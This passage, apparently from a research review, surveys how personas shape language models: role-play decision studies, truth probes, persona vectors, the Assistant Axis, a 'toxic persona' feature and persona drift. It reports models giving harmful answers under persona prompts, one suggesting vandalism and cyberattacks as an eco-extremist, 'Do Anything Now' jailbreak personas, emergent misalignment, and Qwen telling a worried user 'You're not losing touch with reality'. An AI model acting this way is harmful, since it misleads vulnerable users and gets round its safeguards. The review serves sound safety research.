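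The replays contained 3,846 decision points, where a character made a consequential choice. A judge model rated how forcefully the character should act, given its persona. The scale ran from yielding to holding back, pressing, openly opposing and finally crossing a line, for example through threats, theft or deception. The researchers then regenerated each decision without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories, and the story so far. Their main analysis covers the 2,824 decisions made by characters who showed in interviews during the story that they still knew who they were.

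The characters acted within what the persona allowed in 80 to 86 per cent of these decisions, depending on the model. This overstates the persona's effect, because in about three quarters of the decisions, the action the model chose without the persona also fitted it. The persona demonstrably changed the action to a fitting one in only 7 per cent of decisions with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16 to 18 per cent with the other models.

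The next table groups the decisions by what the persona called for. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the share of actions that were milder than the persona called for.

| The persona calls for | Share of decisions | Model does it with persona | Model does it without persona | Milder action with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 4.5 | 67 | 59 | 0 |
| Holding back | 6.8 | 69 | 66 | 3 |
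| Pressing | 52.9 | 86 | 80 | 3 |
| Opposing | 18.3 | 85 | 70 | 8 |
| Crossing a line | 17.5 | 80 | 66 | 20 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the persona defines the character, but how far the character will go depends on the model. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder in one case out of five, and GPT-5.5 did so most often. Characters held back even when they knew their roles well. One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this perfectly in every interview, but when her persona called for force, she backed away, just as the model did without the persona. Across all the characters, interview scores barely correlated with how often the persona changed their decisions.

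The whole stories showed similar caution. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but all six replays end without her accepting or refusing. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, whereas 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran the surrounding world in every replay, so some of this shared caution could have come from it rather than from the models playing the characters.

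The experiment may also underestimate the persona's effect. When the researchers removed the persona for a single decision, they left in the prompt the earlier scenes, where the character had already acted under it. Those scenes also prompt the model to play the character, much like the sample conversations of 2021. This could explain why a supposedly cautious model still crossed the line in 66 per cent of the cases where the missing persona called for it. Some of what the study counts as the model's default may be a character the model inferred from the earlier scenes.

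### Reading truth from the activations

A model that calls the Sun a satellite of the Earth while playing a medieval astronomer might still represent the statement as false. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with truth probes. A truth probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations. The researchers gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements and recorded its activations at the last token of each one. They then found the weights w and the constant b that best separated the two groups with the formula

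score = w · h + b.

Here h is the list of activations, and w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. A high score means the activations resemble those for true statements. The probe can then score a new statement without anyone asking the model whether the statement is true.

For each of fifteen historical personas, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and another 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin's first set, for example, included the claim that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the model treats them can't come from their truth and should reflect the persona.

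A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the historical figure in every answer to questions about its name, birthplace, era and work. The probe scores changed much less. What did change is a quantity the researchers call the protection gap:

protection gap = change in score for believed falsehoods − change in score for rejected falsehoods.

Suppose both kinds of falsehood score −2.0 before the prompt, and afterwards the aether statement scores −2.1 and the statement Darwin would have rejected scores −3.0. The scores change by −0.1 and −1.0, so the gap is 0.9. The actual gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with 32 biographical examples and 0.93 after fine-tuning on the persona. With a system prompt, the gap was positive for all fifteen personas, so the character affects the model's activations as well as its words.

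But a positive gap is still far from belief. In the example, the probe scores the aether statement no higher than before. The persona only kept its score from dropping as the other statement's did. The researchers also used a scale on which 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. After fine-tuning, the believed falsehoods scored 0.43, compared with 0.86 for facts that were accepted then and are still true now. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' score by only 0.05, so these plausible mistakes must already have scored about 0.38 before the model had any persona.

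The model's behaviour under challenge supports the same conclusion. The researchers put one of the believed falsehoods into the model's own reply, then wrote "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned Llama stood by the false claim 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements from the same era. The prompted versions stood by the false claims even less often. The fine-tuned model often stayed in character when it retracted a claim, so losing the persona doesn't fully explain the retractions.

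### Training that goes further

Some kinds of training changed the representation of truth more. One was character training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for it. The researchers write about ten first-person statements describing the character. Another model answers requests in that character, and the model being trained learns to prefer those answers to its own. It then writes reflections on itself and holds conversations with itself, and is trained on those too.

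Using Llama 3.3 70B, Sturgeon and colleagues compared this method with ordinary persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. For each, they measured how far false statements moved towards the true end of the scale, how often the model stood by them, and how often it relied on them when answering a related question.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
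|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The character-trained Llama also denied modern facts unknown to the historical figure more often than the original model, by 37.5 percentage points. This comes closer to realising a role than any result from prompting. A smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, maintained the false claims 42 per cent of the time after character training, and its probe scores moved less than Llama's.

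Emergent misalignment had the largest effect on the probe, which is odd because the misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6 per cent of open questions. The researchers hypothesise that role-play selects a character the model already contains and leaves its modern knowledge alone, while misalignment training changes how the model associates harm, authority and truth. The comparison also mixes different kinds of statements, since the 0.28 comes from claims such as denials of historical atrocities and the other two figures come from outdated beliefs. The researchers did rule out the simpler explanation that the misaligned models had just had more training.

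### What a truth probe can miss

A probe may respond to something that only correlates with truth in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play fifteen characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a loyal Party member from *1984*. They tested whether eight published probes could distinguish the characters' false answers from the Assistant's correct ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance.

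Most of the probes did well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but in that setup a probe can succeed just by detecting the persona prompt. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, two probes that had scored close to 0.9 on Llama 3.3 70B fell below 0.5. Many of the probes responded to whether an answer complied with an instruction, and under a flat-earther prompt the false answer is the one that complies.

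The researchers trained a new probe on data in which obeying the instruction often meant giving the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on Llama. So when the model plays a flat-earther, a simple classifier can still tell from its activations that the Earth is round. This supports the main conclusion about role-play. But a probe trained similarly to the one Sturgeon and colleagues used scored only 0.61 on the same model in this test, which raises doubts about their probe. Sturgeon's group had found that their probe works on chats only in the deeper layers, so a different choice of layer may explain part of the discrepancy.

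von Klinski and colleagues also object that the earlier study had the user make the false statements, so the model might never have made them itself. Sturgeon's group report that moving the statements to the model's own turn made little difference.

There is stronger evidence that the model takes on the character. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a scripted conversation in which a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Before the conversation, a probe classified the correct answers to questions about chakras as true. Afterwards it classified the wrong answers as true, and the model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78 per cent to zero. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99 to 95 per cent. The probe's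 training had included prompts telling the model to give the opposite of the real answer, so the probe had already learned to ignore that kind of instruction.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's reading swung depending on which side was speaking. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun, clearly presented as science fiction, had very little effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play, because a change in what the model knows should not reverse each time the speaker changes.

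These results may be compatible with the flat-earther ones. The chakra script lasted for several turns, while each flat-earther answered a single question. Training data also contains much more disagreement about chakras and machine consciousness than about the shape of the Earth, so the model's defaults on those topics may have been weaker. Still, the results mean that a role can change what a probe classifies as true, at least on the topic of the conversation.

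Von Klinski and colleagues define the model's default belief as what the Assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that every voice is a role, then the Assistant is also a role, and the new probe has found the Assistant's beliefs while the model plays a flat-earther, not the beliefs of a true self.

### Can a system prompt go as deep as training?

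Berczi and colleagues concluded that, in models that readily take on personas, a two-sentence system prompt instils a persona at least as deeply as fine-tuning does. They compared the two methods in GPT-4.1, using Voldemort and Stalin as the personas. The prompt matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on every measure of identity, though fine-tuning produced more misaligned answers to some questions. Rewording the Voldemort prompt made little difference as long as it still told the model to stay in character.

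A reader of their article doubted the result, citing experiments by Maiya and colleagues, who gave three small models eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and over-apologetic ones. The researchers sent 500 requests and added an instruction, worded in eight ways, to drop any role-play and answer as the model's real self. They then tested whether a classifier could recognise the persona from the reply. When the persona came from a system prompt, the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Character training preserved the persona best on average, while steering did well in two of the three models and poorly in the other.

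Model size may explain the disagreement, since all of Maiya's models had fewer than 10 billion weights and larger models generally follow system prompts better. But the two studies also tested different things. A model playing Voldemort passes the identity test if it keeps identifying itself as Voldemort, whereas Maiya's classifier had to recognise a manner, which a model can lose within a sentence. Voldemort is also a famous character who appears in a great deal of text, unlike the "over-apologetic assistant".

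The Voldemort prompt also had an advantage because it told the model to answer everything in character. A model that ranks the system prompt above a user's request will follow that instruction and stay in character, which counts as depth in the score. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" on its own still scored 0.85.

Fine-tuning is no more uniform than prompting. Character training used 12,000 transcripts of self-reflection and conversation on top of its first stage, while other personas come from a few hundred examples. The effect can also depend on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models to give unsafe advice by changing only three neighbouring layers at a time. Training the last three layers could teach a model to give unsafe medical advice, and the behaviour spread to other subjects much less than when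 the first three were trained. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made hardly any difference.

The best evidence on a large model comes from the historical personas, because Sturgeon and colleagues used a system prompt, fine-tuning and character training on the same Llama model with 70 billion weights. The model claimed the character's identity about equally often with the system prompt (100 per cent) and after fine-tuning (98 per cent). But on open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge rated the prompted model 59 out of 100 for staying in character and the fine-tuned model 87. Character training then made the model far more likely to stand by the character's mistaken beliefs. The trained models also had the persona's system prompt during these tests, so the differences show what training added to a prompt, even in a large model that takes on personas easily.

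## What changes inside the model when a prompt sets a persona?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any persona it sets must appear in the activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many researchers think a trait such as cruelty corresponds to a direction in this space. If so, a prompt that makes a model crueller should move its activations in that direction, and adding the direction to the activations should make the model crueller without any prompt.

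### Computing a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a standard way to find these directions, which they called persona vectors. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen's team found vectors for seven traits in two small chat models: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) applied the method to a small Llama model with 3 billion weights. For empathy, they had Claude write five pairs of system prompts and 40 situations, such as a close friend losing a job. One prompt in each pair called for understanding and care, and the other called for giving only facts and dismissing the person's feelings as irrelevant. Llama responded to every situation under all ten prompts, for a total of 400 answers.

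GPT-4.1 mini then rated the empathy of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers kept answers to the caring prompts only if they scored above 50, and answers to the cold prompts only if they scored below 50. This removes cases where the model ignored its instructions. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers of each kind, and subtracted one average from the other:

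persona vector = average for empathetic answers − average for cold answers.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as their topics. What remains should mostly reflect empathy, along with anything else that differs between the sets, such as answer length.

The position of a new prompt along the vector v is

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖,

where a is the list of activations at the prompt's last token and ‖v‖ is the length of the vector. Imagine a model with only two activations, which average (5, 2) in empathetic answers and (2, −2) in cold ones. The persona vector is (3, 4), and its length is 5. The empathetic average scores (5×3 + 2×4)/5 = 4.6 and the cold average scores −0.4. A new system prompt with activations (4, 3) scores 4.8, which suggests an empathetic persona before the model has written a word.

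Some of these directions form very early. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for them at 17 points during the pre-training of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, though the one for humour was still weak at the end. Vectors from early in pre-training could also steer the finished chat model, so post-training evidently kept these directions.

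But the earliest vectors pointed in rather different directions from the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). If such different vectors can produce the same trait, a vector that produces it isn't necessarily the exact direction the model uses.

### Reading a trait before the answer

To check their scores, Karny and colleagues had Claude write 25 more system prompts for each trait, five at each of five strengths. They then measured how well the requested strength accounted for the score. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 0.34 for hallucination, which the researchers think is harder to elicit consistently.

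The researchers compared the score with the strength that Claude had been asked to write into the prompt, so these figures don't show how well the score predicts the model's answers. A prompt that requests toxicity might score high even if the model's answer isn't toxic. The figures also cover the whole range from very weak to very strong requests, and a score can separate those extremes well but predict poorly which of two similar prompts will have more effect. The researchers chose the layer with the best average fit, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

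In the same study, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits from their own system prompts. Their predictions differed significantly from the activation scores on 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. This is some evidence that people misjudge the effects of their prompts, but errors in the scores may explain part of the difference.

### The Assistant Axis

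Researchers have to name a trait before they can compute a persona vector for it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead started with many characters and looked for the main differences between them. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and prepared five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that the characters should answer differently, such as what the model thinks of people who take credit for others' work.

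Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so a role such as "robot" could produce two vectors if the model sometimes admitted to being an AI. Each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

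They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the next most variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 of these directions were enough to account for 70 per cent of the variation among roles. So a few broad differences separate most of the characters, even though the activations have thousands of dimensions.

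The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. When the models answered as themselves, their activations were very close to the consultants' end of this component but nearer the middle of the other leading ones. The later components were harder to interpret. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

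Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average for fully played roles.

This direction is similar to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The researchers recommend using this direction because the first component may not measure the same thing in every model.

The result doesn't depend on the particular list of roles. When the researchers repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead, the first component again ran from qualities expected of the Assistant, such as calmness and conscientiousness, to qualities such as flippancy and bitterness.

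Something like the axis also exists in base models. When the researchers ran answers from Gemma's chat version through its base version, they found nearly identical components in both. This shows that the base model represents the differences between these characters when it reads their words, but not that it would use those representations when writing.

Steering provides that evidence. The researchers took the axis from chat models, added it to the activations of two base models, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already represented helpful human characters before post-training, which probably added the association with being an AI.

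### Steering along the axis

Chat models often play professional roles without giving up their identity as an AI. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it said Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the Assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo. Under this kind of steering, Qwen tended to invent human lives, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they had been given.

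Steering in the opposite direction, towards the Assistant, made prompted personas less likely to give harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt describing someone likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers in 65 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when given the question alone. With steering, the rate fell significantly, and the models usually gave harmless answers instead of refusing. For example, when Llama played an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts with it.

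Changing the activations directly gives better evidence about prompts than a correlation would. If moving the activations back towards the Assistant undoes part of a persona prompt's effect, the prompt probably worked partly by moving them away.

A model's position on the axis also partly predicts whether its next answer will be harmful. In another test, the model answered a harmless question in one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explains only about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. One reason is that the axis measures how far the model is from the Assistant, but not what kind of character it has become. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Positions near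 the Assistant end were more informative because they very rarely led to harmful answers.

*Many Are My Names* uses a similar axis, but only as a measuring scale, and doesn't claim that it is the one true Assistant direction. It found that features associated with narrative text also move a model along this scale. The difference between speaking as the Assistant and playing a character may therefore depend partly on how the Assistant's replies differ from stories. If so, a reading far from the Assistant could mean that the text has become more like fiction, that the model is speaking as someone else, or both.

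### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Researchers can also look for directions without first naming traits or roles, by training a sparse autoencoder. This second neural network learns to rebuild the model's activations by adding together a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most after fine-tuning. Then they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

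OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, the most powerful of the features it identifies. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoon villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. In ordinary text, the feature is most active on the words of morally dubious characters, such as a wartime transcript of German airmen laughing about firing on a crowd at an English market.

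The same feature is very active when a prompt tries to get around a chat model's rules by giving it a new persona, such as "Do Anything Now", a character that supposedly has no restrictions. So this kind of prompt and training on bad car advice can activate the same feature. Three of the other features concern sarcasm, and in chat logs they are most active on instructions to be a sarcastic assistant.

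Marks and colleagues see this as support for their view that training and prompts both act as evidence about who is speaking. They also draw on Chen's work, which found that system prompts, in-context examples and training data can all move a model along the same persona vectors. Beckmann and Butlin point out that some simple forms of fine-tuning can learn to add one fixed vector to the activations at every token. If that vector points along a persona direction, the training is mathematically the same as steering.

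The evidence is stronger for training than for prompts. Wang and colleagues changed the behaviour of fine-tuned models by subtracting the feature, but they report only that it is active under persona prompts. It could be active because the model recognises a request for a villain, whether or not it goes on to play one. Li and colleagues found that misalignment spreads differently after prompting than after fine-tuning, which is another reason for caution.

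The toxic persona feature also captures only part of a character. Steering a model with it produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single feature.

The feature can reveal a change that behavioural tests miss. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the feature's activity had already risen substantially, but the misalignment score was still zero.

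Similar features exist in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in four open models, fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the Assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

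### Combining steering with examples

In the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, steering with strength m adds a·m to the log odds that the examples have already produced. The two effects should add up in this way if a persona corresponds to a direction. Suppose that the log odds of the persona are w · h + k, where h is the list of activations, and w and k are fixed. Steering replaces h with h + m·d, where d is the steering direction, so the log odds become

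w · (h + m·d) + k = (w · h + k) + m(w · d).

The extra term doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. The constant a in the formula corresponds to w · d.

Steering always adds the same amount to the log odds, but its effect on behaviour depends heavily on the prompt. The table shows the probability of the persona with and without steering that adds 2 to the log odds, using the earlier invented case with b = −6, γ = 2 and α = 0.5.

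| Examples | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

Steering barely changes the behaviour when the prompt contains no examples or a great many, but with four examples it raises its probability from about one in eight to one in two. An intervention that looked harmless on an empty prompt could therefore have a large effect on a prompt that had already brought the model close to the persona.

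Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence that updates it. Their formula adds the two effects, and its good fit supports adding them. The fit can't confirm the interpretation, because steering would also add a constant if it acted as a fixed piece of extra evidence. They also found that steering vectors computed from prompts with several examples worked less well than vectors of the same length computed from single questions, which they can't explain.

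### Where the methods fall short

Persona vectors can only measure traits that someone has thought of and that the model will display. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on two open models and rated how strongly each trait was expressed from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added at most 10 points, and steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10. They called the rest intractable.

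| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 28 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 | 1 |

Steering hardly changed some traits, including all nine that concern carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented. This is partly because a trait that already scores 95 has little room to rise on the scale.

Evil was the only trait without a vector, because the OpenAI model refused to write evil answers and the researchers had nothing to average. But a vector from a fine-tuned version of the same model did bring out the trait in the original, so failing to compute a vector doesn't show that a model lacks the trait.

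Steering has no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and in others it works only at certain layers. Beckmann and Butlin report that it is most effective in a narrow band of layers near the middle of the model and does almost nothing in late layers. They think this is because a persona vector influences which of its existing patterns of reasoning the model uses, and this selection is complete by the late layers. OpenAI notes that steering can be a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes become incoherent or stop abruptly at the strengths needed to cause misalignment.

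A vector may also work worse outside the setting it came from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effects dropped significantly when models had to summarise texts or write emails. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that how a model represents a trait, such as assertiveness, depends on which persona it is playing. This is a serious problem for studying prompts, because researchers usually compute a trait's vector from the default Assistant, and the vector may become less reliable the further a prompt moves the model from that persona.

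A vector's name can also be misleading. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors overlap with the tendency to refuse requests, so steering against one trait can change how safe a model is in other ways. The side effects were mostly good, except for sycophancy in Llama.

In *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, the vectors for traits from standard personality frameworks were nearly independent, while those for traits from an improvised list overlapped considerably. But when the researchers made the vectors mathematically independent, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

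Marks and colleagues suggest that representations a model learned in pre-training and still uses may be easier to interpret than those it developed during post-training. If so, the familiar villains and helpers that researchers keep finding would make a model seem more like a collection of human characters than it is. Sparse autoencoders don't avoid this bias, and the one used on GPT-4o was trained on pre-training text.

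Finally, a position along a direction is a single number for a whole prompt, so a developer can't tell from it which words were responsible. In tests by Karny and colleagues, shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only when prompts used complete, properly punctuated sentences. A developer who sees a high score for sycophancy would still have to change the prompt piece by piece to find the cause, then read the model's answers to check that its behaviour had changed as well as the score.

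## How long does a prompted persona last?

Because the prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation, it grows with every exchange. Suppose a developer writes a system prompt of 200 tokens and each exchange adds 400. After one exchange the system prompt makes up a third of the text, after ten less than 5 per cent, and after fifty about 1 per cent.

The conversation also provides evidence about who is speaking. If a model has talked like a pirate for ten replies, it has those replies to continue from, which should sustain the persona. Ten plain answers about tax would make it more likely to continue in the voice of an accountant. Persona drift is a gradual move away from the starting persona. The term covers both prompted characters that fade and cases where the Assistant itself becomes a different character.

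### How system prompts fade

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported an early measurement in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a Llama 2 chat model talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To check one copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a test question and had a program score the reply, for instance by detecting the language. Across 200 conversations, the tested copy followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also gradually began following its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

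The researchers suspected that models followed the system prompt less closely as a conversation went on because they gave it less attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. In the part of a smaller Llama model that they examined, the system prompt's share of attention stayed level during each reply and dropped when the user spoke again. It would have shrunk steadily if it depended only on the length of the text. Attention fell along with adherence to the prompt, but this doesn't show that one caused the other.

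Those models are now old, but prompted personas fade in recent ones too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. The same four models also rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 after four turns to 7.6 after 28. The study has no human conversations for comparison, so part of the fall could be natural, since someone who has already described losing their homework may not bring it up again.

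The score was still falling when the conversations ended. By contrast, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and in simulated customer conversations. Leins and colleagues suggest that the other party's requests in such conversations may keep bringing up the goal, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the persona.

### What a fading character turns into

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues followed eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They added test questions at ten points in each conversation. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life, and others were series of ordinary requests, such as one for a shortbread recipe.

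The characters faded in all seven models tested, and faster when the user made ordinary requests. As the characters faded, the models behaved more as they do without a persona. At the start, Gemma 3 playing Lestat answered a question about the most painful way to kill someone, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused. Larger models also lost some of the character, but less than smaller ones. Every conversation fit within the model's length limit, so the character description stayed in the prompt throughout.

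The persona faded over the interviews, even though the model had many chances to speak in character. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence simply accumulates, because each in-character reply should then have strengthened the persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing text dilutes the description until the model returns to its default behavior. Another possibility is that every small lapse into the Assistant's voice becomes an example for the next reply.

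### Which conversations move the Assistant

The Assistant can drift as well. Lu and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 without a system prompt. A stronger model played the user, based on a short profile of a person and a topic. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems of the kind people take to therapy, and the philosophy of AI. Each category had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the researchers repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. They tracked each tested model's position on the Assistant Axis.

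In coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy, they moved much further away. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

The content of the most recent user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading term. The latest message seems to set the model's position, which moves steadily in one direction when the user's messages do. The effect of the latest message is hard to separate from drift, though, because each message also depends on the conversation so far.

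Emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved models away from the Assistant persona, while practical questions moved them back. In one conversation, Qwen gave unethical advice after a prompt cast it as an information broker involved in insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of its runs. This fits the finding that characters fade faster when users ask for recipes.

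Moving away from the Assistant can do harm even when nobody intends it. In another conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

Simulated users are a weakness of this design, because models influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models. When a model debated a copy of itself, it settled into a recognisable manner of its own, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they tended to become more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by using three simulated users, but they agree that a study with real people is needed.

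### Long coding sessions

Programmers now use coding agents in sessions with thousands of steps. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure drift in such sessions. Its main comparison uses one real 1,242-turn session between a programmer and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers cut copies of the session at twelve points. At the end of each copy they asked an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later ones. They also asked the question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the Assistant), which gives

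drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

After filler, Sonnet 4.5 replied that it has no personal preferences, which scored 3. After part of the session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30, the threshold the researchers used. Among models tested at all twelve points, the gap ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and one of NVIDIA's models. Neither the developer nor training in step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, although Anthropic developed both it and Haiku 4.5.

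Drift appeared quickly, after a single step in Sonnet 4.5 and within 25 steps in Sonnet 4.6. Compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a session with a summary, didn't reliably remove it. Across 169 compactions in 57 donated sessions, the average gap changed by only −0.03.

The main limitation is that only Sonnet 4.5 was continuing its own session in the main comparison. The other models received Claude's replies as if they had written them. A GPT model that answers in Claude's chatty manner may just be continuing in the style of its prompt, as Askell and colleagues would have predicted. The gap was also about as large when the researchers shuffled the session or used an unrelated one, so it doesn't depend on a particular history.

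The size of the effect is also uncertain. The main judge's scores gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165 over the 57 sessions, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. The judges' scores all showed more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models added in September 2026, the gap in the main judge's scores was 1.20 for Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

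### Do the two findings on coding conflict?

Ding and colleagues present their result as the opposite of Lu and colleagues' finding for coding, but the two studies probably measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models helped with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about the model's tastes and experiences, and counted a stated preference as drift. A model can prefer Python and still be a helpful programming assistant. Questions about identity, such as "Who are you?", produced an average gap of only 0.09, even in six models that drifted on other questions.

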